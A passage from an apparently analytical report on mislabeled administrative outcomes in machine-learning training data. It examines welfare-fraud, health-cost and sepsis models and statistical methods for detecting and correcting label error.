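Another dataset, handled more carefully, comes from mathlib, a shared library of mathematics that computers can check. Contributors propose changes, and volunteer maintainers merge a proposal or someone closes it. Merging would seem to mean acceptance and closing to mean rejection.

In the subset that Spangher and colleagues examined, 504 of 985 rejections (51 percent) had closed without any review. Some conflicted with other changes, some were waiting for another proposal, and others were unfinished or had moved elsewhere. The researchers removed these cases because no maintainer had read the code. Otherwise, about half of the "rejected" examples would have taught the model to treat ordinary delays as signs of bad mathematics.

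The mathlib dataset includes accepted proposals that had no review comments, on the view that a merge without objections is a real approval. This is reasonable because merging a proposal into mathlib requires a decision, though closing one may not. Removing the unread proposals also means that the labels cover only a selected subset. The same reasoning doesn't apply to insurance claims, because an insurer can pay a claim without anyone considering whether the care was necessary.

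#### Labels that belong to a larger decision

Another task in CreativePreferences uses public comments on federal agencies' proposed rules. One label records whether the agency changed the rule in response to a comment. Spangher and colleagues found that in 63 percent of the proceedings with more than one comment, every comment had the same outcome. Within a single proceeding, their models could not identify which comments had led to a change. The label mostly recorded a decision about the whole rule.

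The language model reached an AUC of 0.893 when comments from the same proceeding appeared in both the training and test data, because it could recognize the proceeding. Its AUC fell to 0.602 on new proceedings. A model trained to write comments that this language model scores highly would learn little about persuading an agency.

A second label records whether the agency responded to the comment at all. The negative examples are comments that the researchers' software couldn't match to a response in the agency's published text. Spangher and colleagues warn that they don't know how many matches the software missed, so the negative examples may include comments that the agency did answer.

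#### Labels that select the training examples

In DeonticBench, the label also determines which cases become training examples. Dou and colleagues had a language model translate each case into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules, and ran the program. They kept a program only if its answer matched the label. If it didn't, the model got a second attempt, and if that also failed, they discarded the case.

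For a remanded case, this check would fail a program that found the petitioner ineligible on the facts and pass one that found the petitioner eligible. The result doesn't show whether the program applied the law correctly. Dou and colleagues released the programs for analysis and training, so a developer who trains a model on them could carry the effects of the remand rule into the model even without using the labels.

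## Deployed systems trained on administrative outcomes

When an organization acts on a model's scores, a misleading label can change who gets investigated or who gets extra care. Outsiders have examined four deployed systems closely enough to identify the label, or at least the kind of label, that each one learned from. It is harder to tell how much damage the labels did, because bad results can also come from the choice of training cases, the inputs, the cutoff for action, or what staff do with the score. Michigan's unemployment software is not among the four because it applied fixed rules instead of learning from past decisions.

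| System | Label in the training data | What users took a high score to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam's welfare model | An investigation found that the benefit did not match the person's situation | Likely fraud or unlawful payment |
| Amsterdam's Smart Check | A past case was "investigation worthy" | An application that needs a closer look |
| A care-management score used by American health systems | Medical costs | Medical need |
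| Epic's first sepsis model | A nonclinical record of sepsis | The patient has or will soon have sepsis |

### Rotterdam's welfare model

Rotterdam pays welfare benefits to about 30,000 people and re-examines some of them every year. From 2017 to 2021 it used a machine learning model, first built by the consulting firm Accenture, to choose many of these people. The model gave each recipient a risk score between 0 and 1, and the city typically investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores.

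Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, a nonprofit newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained the model and its source code. They also got the training data, without the labels, because the city had accidentally left it in a file of charts. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes the model as a set of 500 decision trees that used 315 inputs.

#### Fraud and honest mistakes

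The training data covered 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. The city had found that half of them had broken the rules, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), republished from WIRED. Braun and colleagues give the two labels as "yes fraud" and "no fraud". But according to *Re-examining benefit recipients*, in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, each past investigation had concluded either that the city had paid the benefit lawfully or that the payment did not match the person's situation. The second group would include both a person who hid a job and a person who forgot to report a new roommate.

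The label therefore did not separate fraud from honest mistakes, and the city's own account supports this. In *Privacywaakhond tikt Rotterdam op de vingers* (2023), a reply to a city councillor, the city government (Gemeente Rotterdam) says that a re-examination is a periodic interview, not a fraud investigation, and that most of the irregularities it uncovers are errors that need correcting. It adds that fraud investigators work separately, start from a specific tip or signal, and have never used an algorithm. The city concluded that it had not wrongly branded anyone a fraudster.

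This defense is reasonable if the target is a payment that no longer matches the person's circumstances, since that is what the interviewer checked. But the city did not always describe the target that way. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, a report by the city's court of audit, gives the project's name as "analytics uitkeringsfraude" (benefit fraud analytics).

These rules are easy to break by mistake because recipients must immediately report small changes in their finances and living situation. Rotterdam says that many violations stem from this duty, and the WIRED story says that many recipients don't understand the reporting process. DENK Rotterdam's *Check de gemeentelijke check*, a motion that the city council adopted in 2024, mentions accepting a gift, unintentionally failing to report a paid job, and filling out a form incorrectly. People who read Dutch poorly probably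 make more of these mistakes. Julia Dressel, an expert on technology in criminal justice whom WIRED interviewed, argues that the model turned such mistakes into a link between poor Dutch and fraud.

Nobody outside the city knows how many of the positive labels were for deliberate fraud, so the model's success at finding unlawful payments is weak evidence of its ability to find fraud. Rotterdam found some irregularity in about 21 percent of the people it investigated at random, and its internal evaluation rated the model 50 percent better than random selection. If that means 50 percent more irregularities per interview, 1,000 interviews would find about 315 irregularities using the model and 210 using random selection. If one in ten of the irregularities found at random were deliberate, the random interviews would find 21 cases of fraud and 189 mistakes, and the 105 additional irregularities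 found using the model could all be mistakes.

Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), written for a planned successor to the model, also reports that from 2018 to 2021 the model's picks led to more terminated benefits and more repayment demands than random or themed selection did. The comparison is more convincing because the officials who conducted the interviews did not know how the city had selected each person, so a high score could not have influenced their findings. But the city can also stop a benefit or demand repayment because of an honest mistake.

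Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's ROC curve for Braun and colleagues, called its performance "essentially random guessing". This doesn't necessarily contradict the city, because a model can rank most people little better than chance and still do somewhat better among those at the top of the list.

#### How the city chose the training cases

About half of the people in the training data had a positive label, compared with 21 percent of those selected at random. The city had also selected people through anonymous tips, themed checks (of all young men in one neighborhood, for example) and, in later years, the model itself. If half of the training cases were selected at random and 21 percent of those were positive, about 79 percent of the others must have been positive, unless the developers rebalanced the data.

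Even if every label in such a sample is correct, a model trained on it can learn a false pattern. Braun and colleagues give the example of a city that selects women mostly through tips and men through themed checks. If tips uncover more violations, the model will associate women with violations, even if men and women break the rules equally often. They could not test whether this happened because the city would not disclose how it had selected each person.

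Rotterdam's sample included only 52 people under 27, while a representative sample of that size would have included about 880. Even if those 52 had been chosen at random, the share who had broken the rules could easily have differed from the true share by 14 percentage points. Yet age had by far the largest influence on the scores, and younger people scored higher.

According to the Algorithm Register, the model did not process age. Braun and colleagues' account is more reliable, at least for the version in use in 2020 and 2021, because they had the model file and the city's own ranking of its inputs.

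#### Problems in the inputs

Some of the model's faults came from its inputs rather than its labels. Fifty-four of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective assessments. The city converted one comment field to 1 if a caseworker had written anything in it and to 0 if not, so a note that someone was eager to work had the same effect as a note that they were not eager.

Braun and colleagues measured the effect of individual inputs by copying the training data, changing one characteristic for everyone, and scoring both versions. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when everyone had poor Dutch as when everyone had good Dutch. Parents made up almost 1.7 times as large a share of the high-risk group as of the whole dataset. But when the researchers gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, the share flagged was only 1.09 times the expected 10 percent. Most of the difference for parents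 must therefore have come from other characteristics that parents tend to share.

These tests show which inputs raised a score, but not why the model learned to use them. For example, people with poor Dutch might make more mistakes on forms, be reported more often, or commit more fraud. The city refused to release the labels, so Braun and colleagues could not compare error rates between groups or separate the effect of the labels from the effect of case selection.

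Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit, later convened a committee to decide which inputs a city could fairly use. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, report that the committee rejected literacy, gender and neighborhood but accepted age, missed appointments and reminders to supply information. The committee would allow more kinds of input if re-examinations focused less on policing and more on helping people correct their files.

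The label matters here too, although the committee left data quality to existing guidelines. People who need reminders to send documents probably also have more errors in their files, so this input could predict Rotterdam's label well. That would help a city find people who need assistance with forms, but it would be of little use for identifying who is cheating.

#### What happened to the people selected

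Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* reports that since 2018 the city had investigated thousands of people with high scores and ended the benefits of hundreds. Some investigations were only document checks, but others included home visits in which officials reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes to see who lived there. An official review later upheld one mother's complaint about her treatment.

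The city calls a re-examination an interview, so the two sides disagree about what a high score could lead to. How a home visit is conducted is also a separate problem from the label, because a person chosen at random could have been treated the same way. The model affected how likely each person was to be visited.

Rotterdam acknowledged the bias and said that its own tests had shown similar results. It changed the model's inputs four times before it stopped using the model in 2021. It planned to train the successor only on people it had selected at random, which would have avoided the distortion from tips and themed checks. But the label would still have been "lawful" or "unlawful", with mistakes and fraud in the same category. The city abandoned the successor in 2023 because it could not rule out bias linked to people's origin.

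### The childcare-benefit scandal

Much of the Dutch concern about these models comes from the national childcare-benefit scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud over six years (*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI*, Pulitzer Center, 2025, republished from MIT Technology Review). Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021.

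The authority used a machine learning model as one of its ways to choose parents for investigation, and abandoned it after the scandal became public. Braun and colleagues say the extent of the model's role remains unclear. The Dutch data protection authority and the press criticized the model's inputs, which included income and whether a parent was a Dutch national. To judge the label, one would need to know whether parents who had left out a document were labeled the same way as parents who had invented the childcare.

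Without that information, the 35,000 accusations can't be used to measure label error, because the figure includes everyone the authority wrongly accused by any method. Officials also decided whom to accuse and how much money to reclaim, and a better label might not have changed those decisions.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fairer system

Amsterdam began developing Smart Check in 2019 with these failures in mind. The system screened new welfare applications, while Rotterdam's system scored people already receiving welfare. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer applicants and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated.

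Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes a model with 15 inputs, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits. The city left out gender, nationality and age. It also chose a type of model that lets staff see how much each input contributed to a score.

#### The label "investigation worthy"

Amsterdam trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the case was "investigation worthy". This label is close to the decision the model was meant to support, whether an investigator should look at an application, and it is not a finding of fraud.

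But the label may have covered very different events. An investigation could lead the city to reject the application, ask the applicant to correct paperwork errors, or recommend a lower payment. If all three outcomes counted as positive, the model learned to treat paperwork errors like undisclosed savings. Either might justify a closer look, but an ordinary caseworker could ask for a corrected form without involving Amsterdam's investigators, who could also demand bank statements and visit people's homes.

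The city admitted that its labeling was open to subjective interpretation. More than half of the training cases had the positive label, yet more than half of the investigations of applications found no wrongdoing, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy advisor to the city. The two figures may cover different years or different kinds of case, or the city may have labeled some investigations as worthwhile even though they had found nothing.

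Staff normally flagged about 7 percent of cases. A council that represents benefit recipients estimated that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, and called the use of an algorithm disproportionate. How rare Smart Check's target was depends on which figure one uses.

#### Measuring fairness with the same label

The city tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, before the model affected anyone. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged. Their findings are better evidence than the old labels, although the experts still had to decide what was worth investigating.

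The table shows results that Lighthouse Reports gives for the first version of the model. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
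| Labeled as worth investigating | 47% | 60% |

The city judged fairness by the second row, because it wanted each group to bear an equal share of unnecessary investigations. The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by that measure, but against Dutch applicants by the third row, since a flag on a Dutch person was more often wrong. When two groups have different shares of positive labels, as in the last row, a model generally cannot produce equal results for both groups on all of these measures.

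Every row except the first also depends on the labels being right, and a bias test that uses the same labels as the model can't detect a bias in them. If one in five of the non-Dutch applicants whom the model appeared to have flagged correctly had in fact given no good reason for an investigation, the share of non-Dutch applicants wrongly flagged would be about 25 percent instead of 17.7.

Amsterdam ran the same test on its human caseworkers, which few organizations do. The caseworkers wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, the opposite of the model's pattern. The model was trained on the results of cases the caseworkers had chosen, and the way they chose them could explain the difference, though nobody has tested this. If caseworkers sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds, more of those investigations would find nothing. The model would then learn that Dutch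 applicants were low-risk and flag other applicants more often.

#### The pilot

The city reduced the measured bias by giving more weight in training to Western applicants with a positive label and non-Western applicants with a negative one, and less weight to the rest. The model then wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants.

In 2023 Amsterdam used the reweighted model on live applications for about three months. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the official Algorithm Register entry, *Researchworthiness*, gives April to July. The bias returned in the other direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It also wrongly flagged women 22 percent more often than men. The model led to more investigations, but the share that turned up a case worth investigating hardly changed.

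Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations mainly to a cutoff that was too low. The model flagged any application with a score above 0.56, which corresponds to odds of 0.56/0.44, or 1.27, in training data where about half the cases were positive. If only 7 percent of real applications deserved an investigation, those odds must be multiplied by 0.07/0.93, or 0.075, which gives 0.096. An application at the cutoff would then have had only about a 9 percent chance of deserving an investigation.

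This calculation assumes that the investigated cases resembled other applications with the same label. If they did, a higher cutoff would have fixed the problem without any change to the labels. Rotterdam's model was also trained on data with too many positive cases, but the city selected the highest-ranked people, and correcting every score for the excess of positive cases would not have changed the ranking.

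The return of the bias is harder to explain. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the earlier test, and the reweighting may have overcorrected. The subjective labels may also have contributed. We can't separate these causes from the published results.

Amsterdam announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the system. The city had been unusually open, giving the reporters several versions of the model and running their tests on data it could not legally release. The system's entry in the Algorithm Register, last changed in September 2025, still says the model is better than staff at choosing which applications to investigate, although the pilot did not support this.

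### Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

In the best-known American case, the records were accurate but measured the wrong thing. Health systems used a commercial risk score to choose patients for programs that give extra help to people with complex needs. The developers had trained it to predict each patient's future medical costs, on the theory that sicker patients cost more.

In 2019 Obermeyer and colleagues found that Black patients were sicker than white patients who had the same score from a model that predicted health care costs. American health care spends less on Black patients than on white patients with the same illnesses, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs even though it predicted costs accurately. *Ground(less) Truth*, by Guerdan and colleagues, cites this as an example of "label choice bias", in which a poor choice of label created a racial disparity in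 access to care.

Suppose two patients have equally severe diabetes and heart disease. One has good insurance and a clinic nearby, and the health system spends $12,000 on this patient in a year. The other has trouble getting appointments and costs $7,000. A model that predicts both amounts perfectly will rank the first patient higher, and a program that uses this ranking to fill its last place will take that patient. The second patient may need the place more, since trouble getting care is one of the problems the program could help with.

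Costs are not a mixed label, but a model trained on them similarly learns a combination of illness and access to care, although its users want it to predict only illness. Enrollment in such a program may also raise a patient's recorded costs, so a health system that retrained its model on those costs could come to favor patients it had already enrolled.

This case gives unusually direct evidence about the label's effect because the researchers changed only the label and kept the patients, inputs and training method the same. When they trained a model to predict patients' chronic conditions instead of their costs, the highest-scoring group included a larger share of Black patients. The company that made the score then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost, which greatly reduced the disparity.

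Changing the label doesn't remove every source of error. Doctors can only record conditions in patients they see, so a count of diagnoses may also understate the illness of people with little access to care. Even with a perfect label, who ends up in the program depends on the cutoff, which determines how many patients get help, and on doctors' discretion over whom to enroll.

### Epic's sepsis model

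Epic's first sepsis model scored patients in many American hospitals and alerted staff when the predicted risk was high. Liu and colleagues report the results of a 2021 external validation, which tested the model on patients other than those Epic had used to develop it. The model missed 67 percent of the patients with sepsis, even though it produced alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

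The model issued alerts for 18 percent of patients and caught 33 percent of the sepsis cases, while random alerts at the same rate would have caught about 18 percent. If 7 percent of the patients had sepsis, only about one alert in eight was for a patient who had it. Staff who see that many false alarms may start to ignore them, which Liu and colleagues call alert fatigue. This adds to the harm of the wrong predictions themselves, because it can lead a nurse to dismiss a correct alert.

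The label is one likely cause of the model's poor results. Wong, Currey and colleagues list "nonclinical outcome labels" among its faults, most likely meaning the diagnosis codes that hospitals put on bills. Hospitals assign these codes after the patient has left. The codes can show which patients the hospital billed for sepsis, but not when a doctor could first have recognized it, which an early warning depends on.

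The cutoff is another possible cause. A lower one would have caught more cases but triggered more alerts. The 67 percent figure applies to a single cutoff, so it doesn't measure how well the model ranked patients overall. The cutoff can't be the whole explanation, though, because Wong and colleagues also found a modest AUC at some health systems.

Epic's newer version scored better in the same comparison. Epic had changed more than the labels, so the improvement can't be attributed to the labels alone.

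Sepsis warnings can be useful in practice. Liu and colleagues cite one early-warning system that increased treatment and another whose introduction coincided with lower mortality. Those results are closer to what hospitals care about than agreement with any label. But comparing death rates before and after a hospital installs a system can't separate the model's effect from that of other changes made at the same time, such as new staff training.

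## Methods for detecting and repairing the problem

The cheapest repairs to a mixed label use data the organization already holds. The repairs described later need file reviewers, outside knowledge of how the errors arise, or a change in the records themselves.

### Recoding the outcomes

A developer who has reason codes can classify each one, for the chosen target, as a merits denial, a clerical rejection or unclear. Clerical rejections get no merits label. The developer then trains one model on all cases to predict a, the chance of a clerical failure, and another on the cases that reached a merits decision to predict m, the chance of a merits denial. A billing office that wants the overall chance of denial can still calculate it as a + (1 − a) × m.

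The second model still assumes that clerically rejected claims, if reviewed, would have been decided like the reviewed ones. Developers can partly test this assumption by linking resubmissions. They match each rejected claim to later claims for the same patient, clinic, date and procedure, then label the whole chain with the eventual decision on the merits. The matching must allow for changes in the field that caused the rejection, since a claim rejected for a misspelled name will be resubmitted with the spelling corrected.

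Suppose an insurer rejected 1,000 claims for clerical reasons, clinics resubmitted 700 of them, and the insurer refused 14 of those on the merits. Linking the resubmissions to the original claims gives a failure rate of 2 percent among the 700. The rate for all 1,000 is between 1.4 percent, if the other 300 were all sound, and 31.4 percent, if none were. Linking has cut the number of unknown cases from 1,000 to 300, though the 300 may not resemble the rest. Weinreb and Landon's study shows that linking works at scale, but it did not include denial reasons.

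Coarse denial codes limit these methods. On HealthCare.gov, medical necessity accounts for 5 percent of the recorded reasons and "other" for 36 percent, so the true share for medical necessity could be from 5 to 41 percent. The developer can ask the insurer for its internal check numbers, which are often more specific, or treat "other" as a separate class with unknown merits. Dividing the "other" cases proportionally among the known reasons would assume that insurers choose "other" at random.

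Even a precise denial code usually records only one defect. According to KFF, insurers on HealthCare.gov reported about 79 million denial reasons at plan level for 2024 and finally denied about 66 million in-network claims in the same plans. A finally denied claim therefore has at most about 1.2 recorded reasons on average, and probably fewer, because the 79 million include reasons for claims that insurers later paid. This is consistent with a claims system that stops checking after the first failure. Recoding can separate the reasons an insurer recorded, but it can't recover a second defect that the insurer never checked for.

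### Testing what the model predicts

A developer who has inherited a finished model may want to know whether it mostly predicts clerical failures. Psychologists have a similar concern about questionnaires, such as whether a depression test really measures anxiety. They say a measure has *discriminant validity* if it does not capture something it was not meant to measure. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) develops a statistical test of this property for predictive models. One of its motivating cases is Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which used any inaccuracy in a welfare claim as its proxy for fraud and so put honest mistakes in the same category as deliberate fraud.

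The test compares how well the same scores predict a *permissible* outcome, which the developer accepts as a stand-in for the target, and an *impermissible* one, which the model should not be predicting. For a denial model, these could be merits denials and clerical rejections. The steps are:

1. Using cases set aside for the purpose, fit a curve that converts the model's score into a probability for each outcome separately (*Platt scaling*).
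2. On the remaining test cases, calculate a penalty for each prediction. A common choice is *log loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.
3. For each case, subtract the penalty for the permissible outcome from the penalty for the impermissible one.
4. Apply a signed-rank test, which checks whether the positive differences outweigh the negative ones.

The model passes if it predicts the permissible outcome reliably better than the impermissible one. Any other result is inconclusive, because the model may be predicting the wrong outcome or the sample may be too small. With several permissible outcomes, the developer instead ranks the penalties within each case. A developer who tests several models or several impermissible outcomes needs a stricter threshold for passing, since repeated tests make a lucky pass more likely.

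Coston applied the test to a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and college grades. The model passed for gender but failed for race. Its scores predicted race better (AUC 0.89) than first-year grades (AUC 0.63), the outcome it was trained on. A version trained to hide race also failed, although its scores correlated less with race than with grades or bar passage. The COMPAS risk score, which American courts have used to predict reoffending, failed for age under 25 and narrowly failed for race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025.

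A simpler explanation for part of the law school result is that about 93 percent of the students in the data were white. A model that gave everyone a 93 percent chance of being white would have a small penalty for nearly all of them. In the test, race was the best-predicted outcome for 91 percent of students, close to the share who were white. Platt scaling corrects scores that are too high or too low for an outcome, but it doesn't make a lopsided outcome as hard to predict as an evenly split one. The AUC of 0.89 is better evidence that the scores carry information about race.

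In Massachusetts, insurers refuse 0.5 percent of claim lines on clinical grounds and 16.6 percent on administrative ones. A model that gave every line the same score would have an average log loss of about 0.03 for clinical denials and 0.45 for administrative ones, so it would easily pass a test that requires lower loss on clinical denials. A developer could avoid this by testing on a set with equal numbers of clinical and administrative denials, where the uninformative model would have the same loss for both.

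Coston's definition allows the impermissible outcome to be a different event, but she tried the test only on gender, race and age. The test also needs reason codes, because a file that records only "paid" and "denied" doesn't show which denials were clerical. A model could still pass because it predicts merits denials that are themselves wrong.

### Reviewing a sample and correcting the totals

Reviewing a random sample of files provides information missing from the codes. The sample has to include paid claims, because an insurer can pay for unnecessary care without anyone noticing.

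Suppose an insurer denied 2,000 of 10,000 claims. Reviewers read 400 denied and 400 paid files, chosen at random within each group, and judge whether the care in each file fails the merits test.

| Recorded outcome | Claims | Files read | Judged to fail | Estimated failures in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denied | 2,000 | 400 | 60 (15%) | 300 |
| Paid | 8,000 | 400 | 8 (2%) | 160 |

The estimated failure rate is 460 out of 10,000, or 4.6 percent. Dividing the 68 failures by the 800 files read would give 8.5 percent, which is wrong because the reviewers read a much larger share of the denied files.

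#### The Rogan–Gladen formula

The review also gives the sensitivity and specificity of the record. "Denied" caught 300 of 460 failures, or 65.2 percent, and the insurer paid 7,840 of the 9,540 sound claims, or 82.2 percent. The *Rogan–Gladen formula*, which epidemiologists use to correct the results of imperfect medical tests, turns a recorded rate into a true one:

true rate = (recorded rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

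For the reviewed year this is (0.20 + 0.822 − 1) / (0.652 + 0.822 − 1) = 0.022 / 0.474, or 4.6 percent, as in the table. The formula is useful for a period or region that nobody has reviewed. If the insurer denied 22 percent of claims the next year, the formula gives a true rate of 8.8 percent.

That estimated jump is correct only if the record still has the same kinds of error at the same rates. If the insurer had instead introduced a longer form and more clinics had filled it out wrongly, a fall in specificity from 82.2 to 80.1 percent would have produced the same 22 percent with no change in the true rate. The mixed label makes this failure likely, because a change in billing rules alters specificity. Reviewing a few hundred new files each year would be safer than reusing the old error rates. If the formula gives a negative rate, the error rates are wrong for that population or the sample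 was too small.

#### Correcting the loss

The same error rates can correct a model's training. A *noise matrix* lists the chance that each true class receives each recorded label. As before, ρ₋ is the chance that a sound claim is recorded as denied and ρ₊ the chance that a failing claim is recorded as paid. During training, a model pays a penalty, or *loss*, for each prediction. Let L₁ be the loss if the claim truly fails and L₀ the loss if it is sound. Natarajan and colleagues' correction replaces the usual loss with

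- for a recorded denial: [(1 − ρ₋) × L₁ − ρ₊ × L₀] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)
- for a recorded payment: [(1 − ρ₊) × L₀ − ρ₋ × L₁] / (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋)

Suppose ρ₋ is 0.15, meaning that clerical faults get 15 percent of sound claims denied, and ρ₊ is zero. If the model gives a sound claim a 10 percent chance of failing, its log loss against the true label is 0.105. The corrected loss is 2.303 if the insurer denied the claim and −0.282 if the insurer paid it. Weighted by the 15 and 85 percent chances of those outcomes, the corrected loss also averages 0.105. Over many claims, the model therefore learns as if it had seen the true labels.

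The correction assumes that one pair of error rates fits every case. In the example of the two groups of clinics, patients were equally likely to need their care, but clerical mistakes affected 10 percent of claims in one group and 25 percent in the other, so the recorded denial rates were 14.5 and 28.75 percent. If the developer corrects both with the average mistake rate of 17.5 percent, the estimated rates of denial on the merits are −3.6 and 13.6 percent, when the true rate is 5 percent for both. The correction works if the developer estimates the error rates separately for each group, but that requires reviewed files from each one, and it may not be obvious which groups matter.

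#### Combining many predictions with a few reviews

Reviews are expensive, so a developer might have software assess every case and reviewers check a sample. *Prediction-powered inference*, which statisticians introduced in 2023, combines the two sets of assessments. It averages the software's assessments over all the cases, then adds the average difference between the reviewers' assessments and the software's on the sample.

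Suppose a language model classifies all 10,000 files and flags 6.2 percent as failing on the merits. Reviewers read a random 400 of the 10,000 and find 20 failures, or 5 percent. The model flagged 24 of the same 400, or 6 percent, including 18 of the 20 failures and 6 sound claims. Its estimate was one percentage point too high on the sample, so the combined estimate is 6.2 − 1, or 5.2 percent.

The 95 percent range from the 400 reviews alone is about 2.9 to 7.1 percent, and adding the language model's predictions narrows it to about 3.7 to 6.7 percent. Reviewers would have to read about 850 files to get a range that narrow on their own. The model can be biased, or even trained on the mixed label, because the formula subtracts its average error, which is measured on the reviewed sample. But if the model had missed 4 of the 20 failures and wrongly flagged 18 sound claims, the combined range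 would be wider than the range from the reviews alone. Later versions of the method avoid this by giving weak predictions less weight.

A developer can measure a denial model's true precision by applying the same calculation to the claims that the model flagged. The method would also suit Schuemie and colleagues' GPT-4 review of patient summaries, where a few hundred human reviews would give an estimate of GPT-4's errors. The reviewed files would have to be a random sample of all the files. If reviewers read only claims that had passed the clerical checks, they would learn the average error for those claims but not for the rest.

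### Modeling how the error arises

Some organizations can't review files because the target is a future event or the records are gone. They can still correct a label if they know enough about its errors.

#### Anchors and past decisions

In their work on counterfactual prediction, Guerdan and colleagues estimate the error rates from *anchors*, cases whose true chance of the outcome is known. If a kind of claim never fails on the merits, all its recorded denials are clerical failures, so its denial rate equals ρ₋. Claims for emergency treatment of a broken leg might come close to this. A kind of claim that always fails on the merits gives ρ₊ in the same way, and a trusted figure for the overall true rate can replace either anchor. Two suitable anchors are enough to calculate both rates. An anchor gives misleading estimates if its paperwork is unusual, as it might be for emergency care.

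Their method also handles decisions that change the outcome. Enrolling a patient in a care program can prevent a heart attack and also change what gets recorded. Training a model to predict how patients would fare without the program requires error rates for unenrolled patients and an adjustment for the fact that they are not a random group. The method uses one third of the data to estimate the error rates for each decision, another to estimate each person's chance of receiving each decision, and the last to train the model with the corrected loss. The training gives more weight to people who received a decision that was unlikely for them.

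Guerdan and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the true outcomes. The table shows each model's share of correct predictions with 60,000 cases. All four models account for past decisions.

| Wrong positives, wrong negatives in the label | Trained on the recorded label | Corrected with estimated error rates | Corrected with known error rates | Trained on the true label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
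| 0%, 40% | 51.4% | 69.1% | 73.7% | 77.1% |
| 20%, 20% | 75.1% | 66.6% | 72.5% | 77.0% |
| 40%, 0% | 61.9% | 64.6% | 75.0% | 76.9% |

The last row is closest to a mixed denial label, whose errors are mostly wrong positives. Correcting with the known error rates raised accuracy by 13 points, but correcting with estimated rates raised it by fewer than 3, even though the anchor assumption held exactly in the simulation. In the middle row, correction made results worse, because errors that are equally common in both directions don't move the best cutoff. Fixing the label alone was not enough either, since a model that was trained on true labels but ignored past decisions was right about 61 percent of the time.

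The method depends on two strong assumptions. Error rates must be the same for all cases that received the same decision, and the inputs must include everything that influenced both the decision and the outcome. If an insurer's physician saw records that the developer lacks, the weights will be wrong, and more data won't fix them.

#### Bayesian measurement models

A *Bayesian measurement model* treats the true outcome as unobserved and describes the steps that lead from it to the recorded one. Researchers use outside knowledge to set a range of plausible values for whatever the data can't determine. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, try this on diabetes, using an American health survey that asked people whether a doctor had diagnosed them and measured their blood sugar.

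An estimated 29 percent of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16 percent of insured ones. In Mikhaeil and colleagues' model, each person has a hidden severity that depends on age, weight and similar facts. A person has diabetes if the severity is above zero, but is diagnosed only if it is above a higher threshold, which is higher still for people without insurance. The researchers chose the diagnosis thresholds to match the published estimates, trained the model on diagnoses alone, and compared its predictions with the blood tests.

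Ordinary models trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk, and including insurance status made their predictions worse. For both insured and uninsured people, the measurement model came close to a model trained on the blood tests. This is a favorable case, because researchers had already measured undiagnosed diabetes in the same national population. The measurement model also assumes that nobody receives a false diagnosis, whereas false positives are the usual error in a mixed denial label.

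An insurer would need a comparable estimate of clerical failure rates for different clinics. Suppose an audit suggests that understaffed clinics make a disqualifying mistake on 20 to 27 percent of claims. If their recorded denial rate is 28.75 percent, the share of their claims that would be denied on the merits is between 2.4 and 10.9 percent. For well-staffed clinics, with a recorded denial rate of 14.5 percent and mistakes on 8 to 12 percent of claims, that share is between 2.8 and 7.1 percent. The second range lies within the first, so the insurer would have no basis for treating patients of understaffed clinics as more likely to request unnecessary care.

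Mikhaeil and colleagues recommend varying the uncertain values in this way when outside knowledge is limited. In a simulated example about arrests, their model predicted true offending almost as well as a model trained on true offending, but they had centered the outside knowledge on the correct values. When they supplied a wrong value for the link between neighborhood and offending, the errors again varied by neighborhood. They also warn that such a correction may need to use a protected characteristic, such as race, which the law may forbid.

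### Changing the inputs

A developer who can't correct the label can leave out inputs that predict the label's errors. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested their rule for dropping inputs on two datasets.

One study covered 25,918 people arrested for felonies in a large American county between 2013 and 2019. A simple model predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, and a fuller model also used whether the arrest happened in a heavily policed area. Nobody can observe every offense, so the researchers simulated offending under a range of assumptions about the neighborhood's effect. The simple model predicted offending better when people from heavily policed areas were assumed less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, and the fuller model predicted it better when they were assumed sufficiently more likely to offend. Researchers can't tell from the arrest data alone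 which assumption is true.

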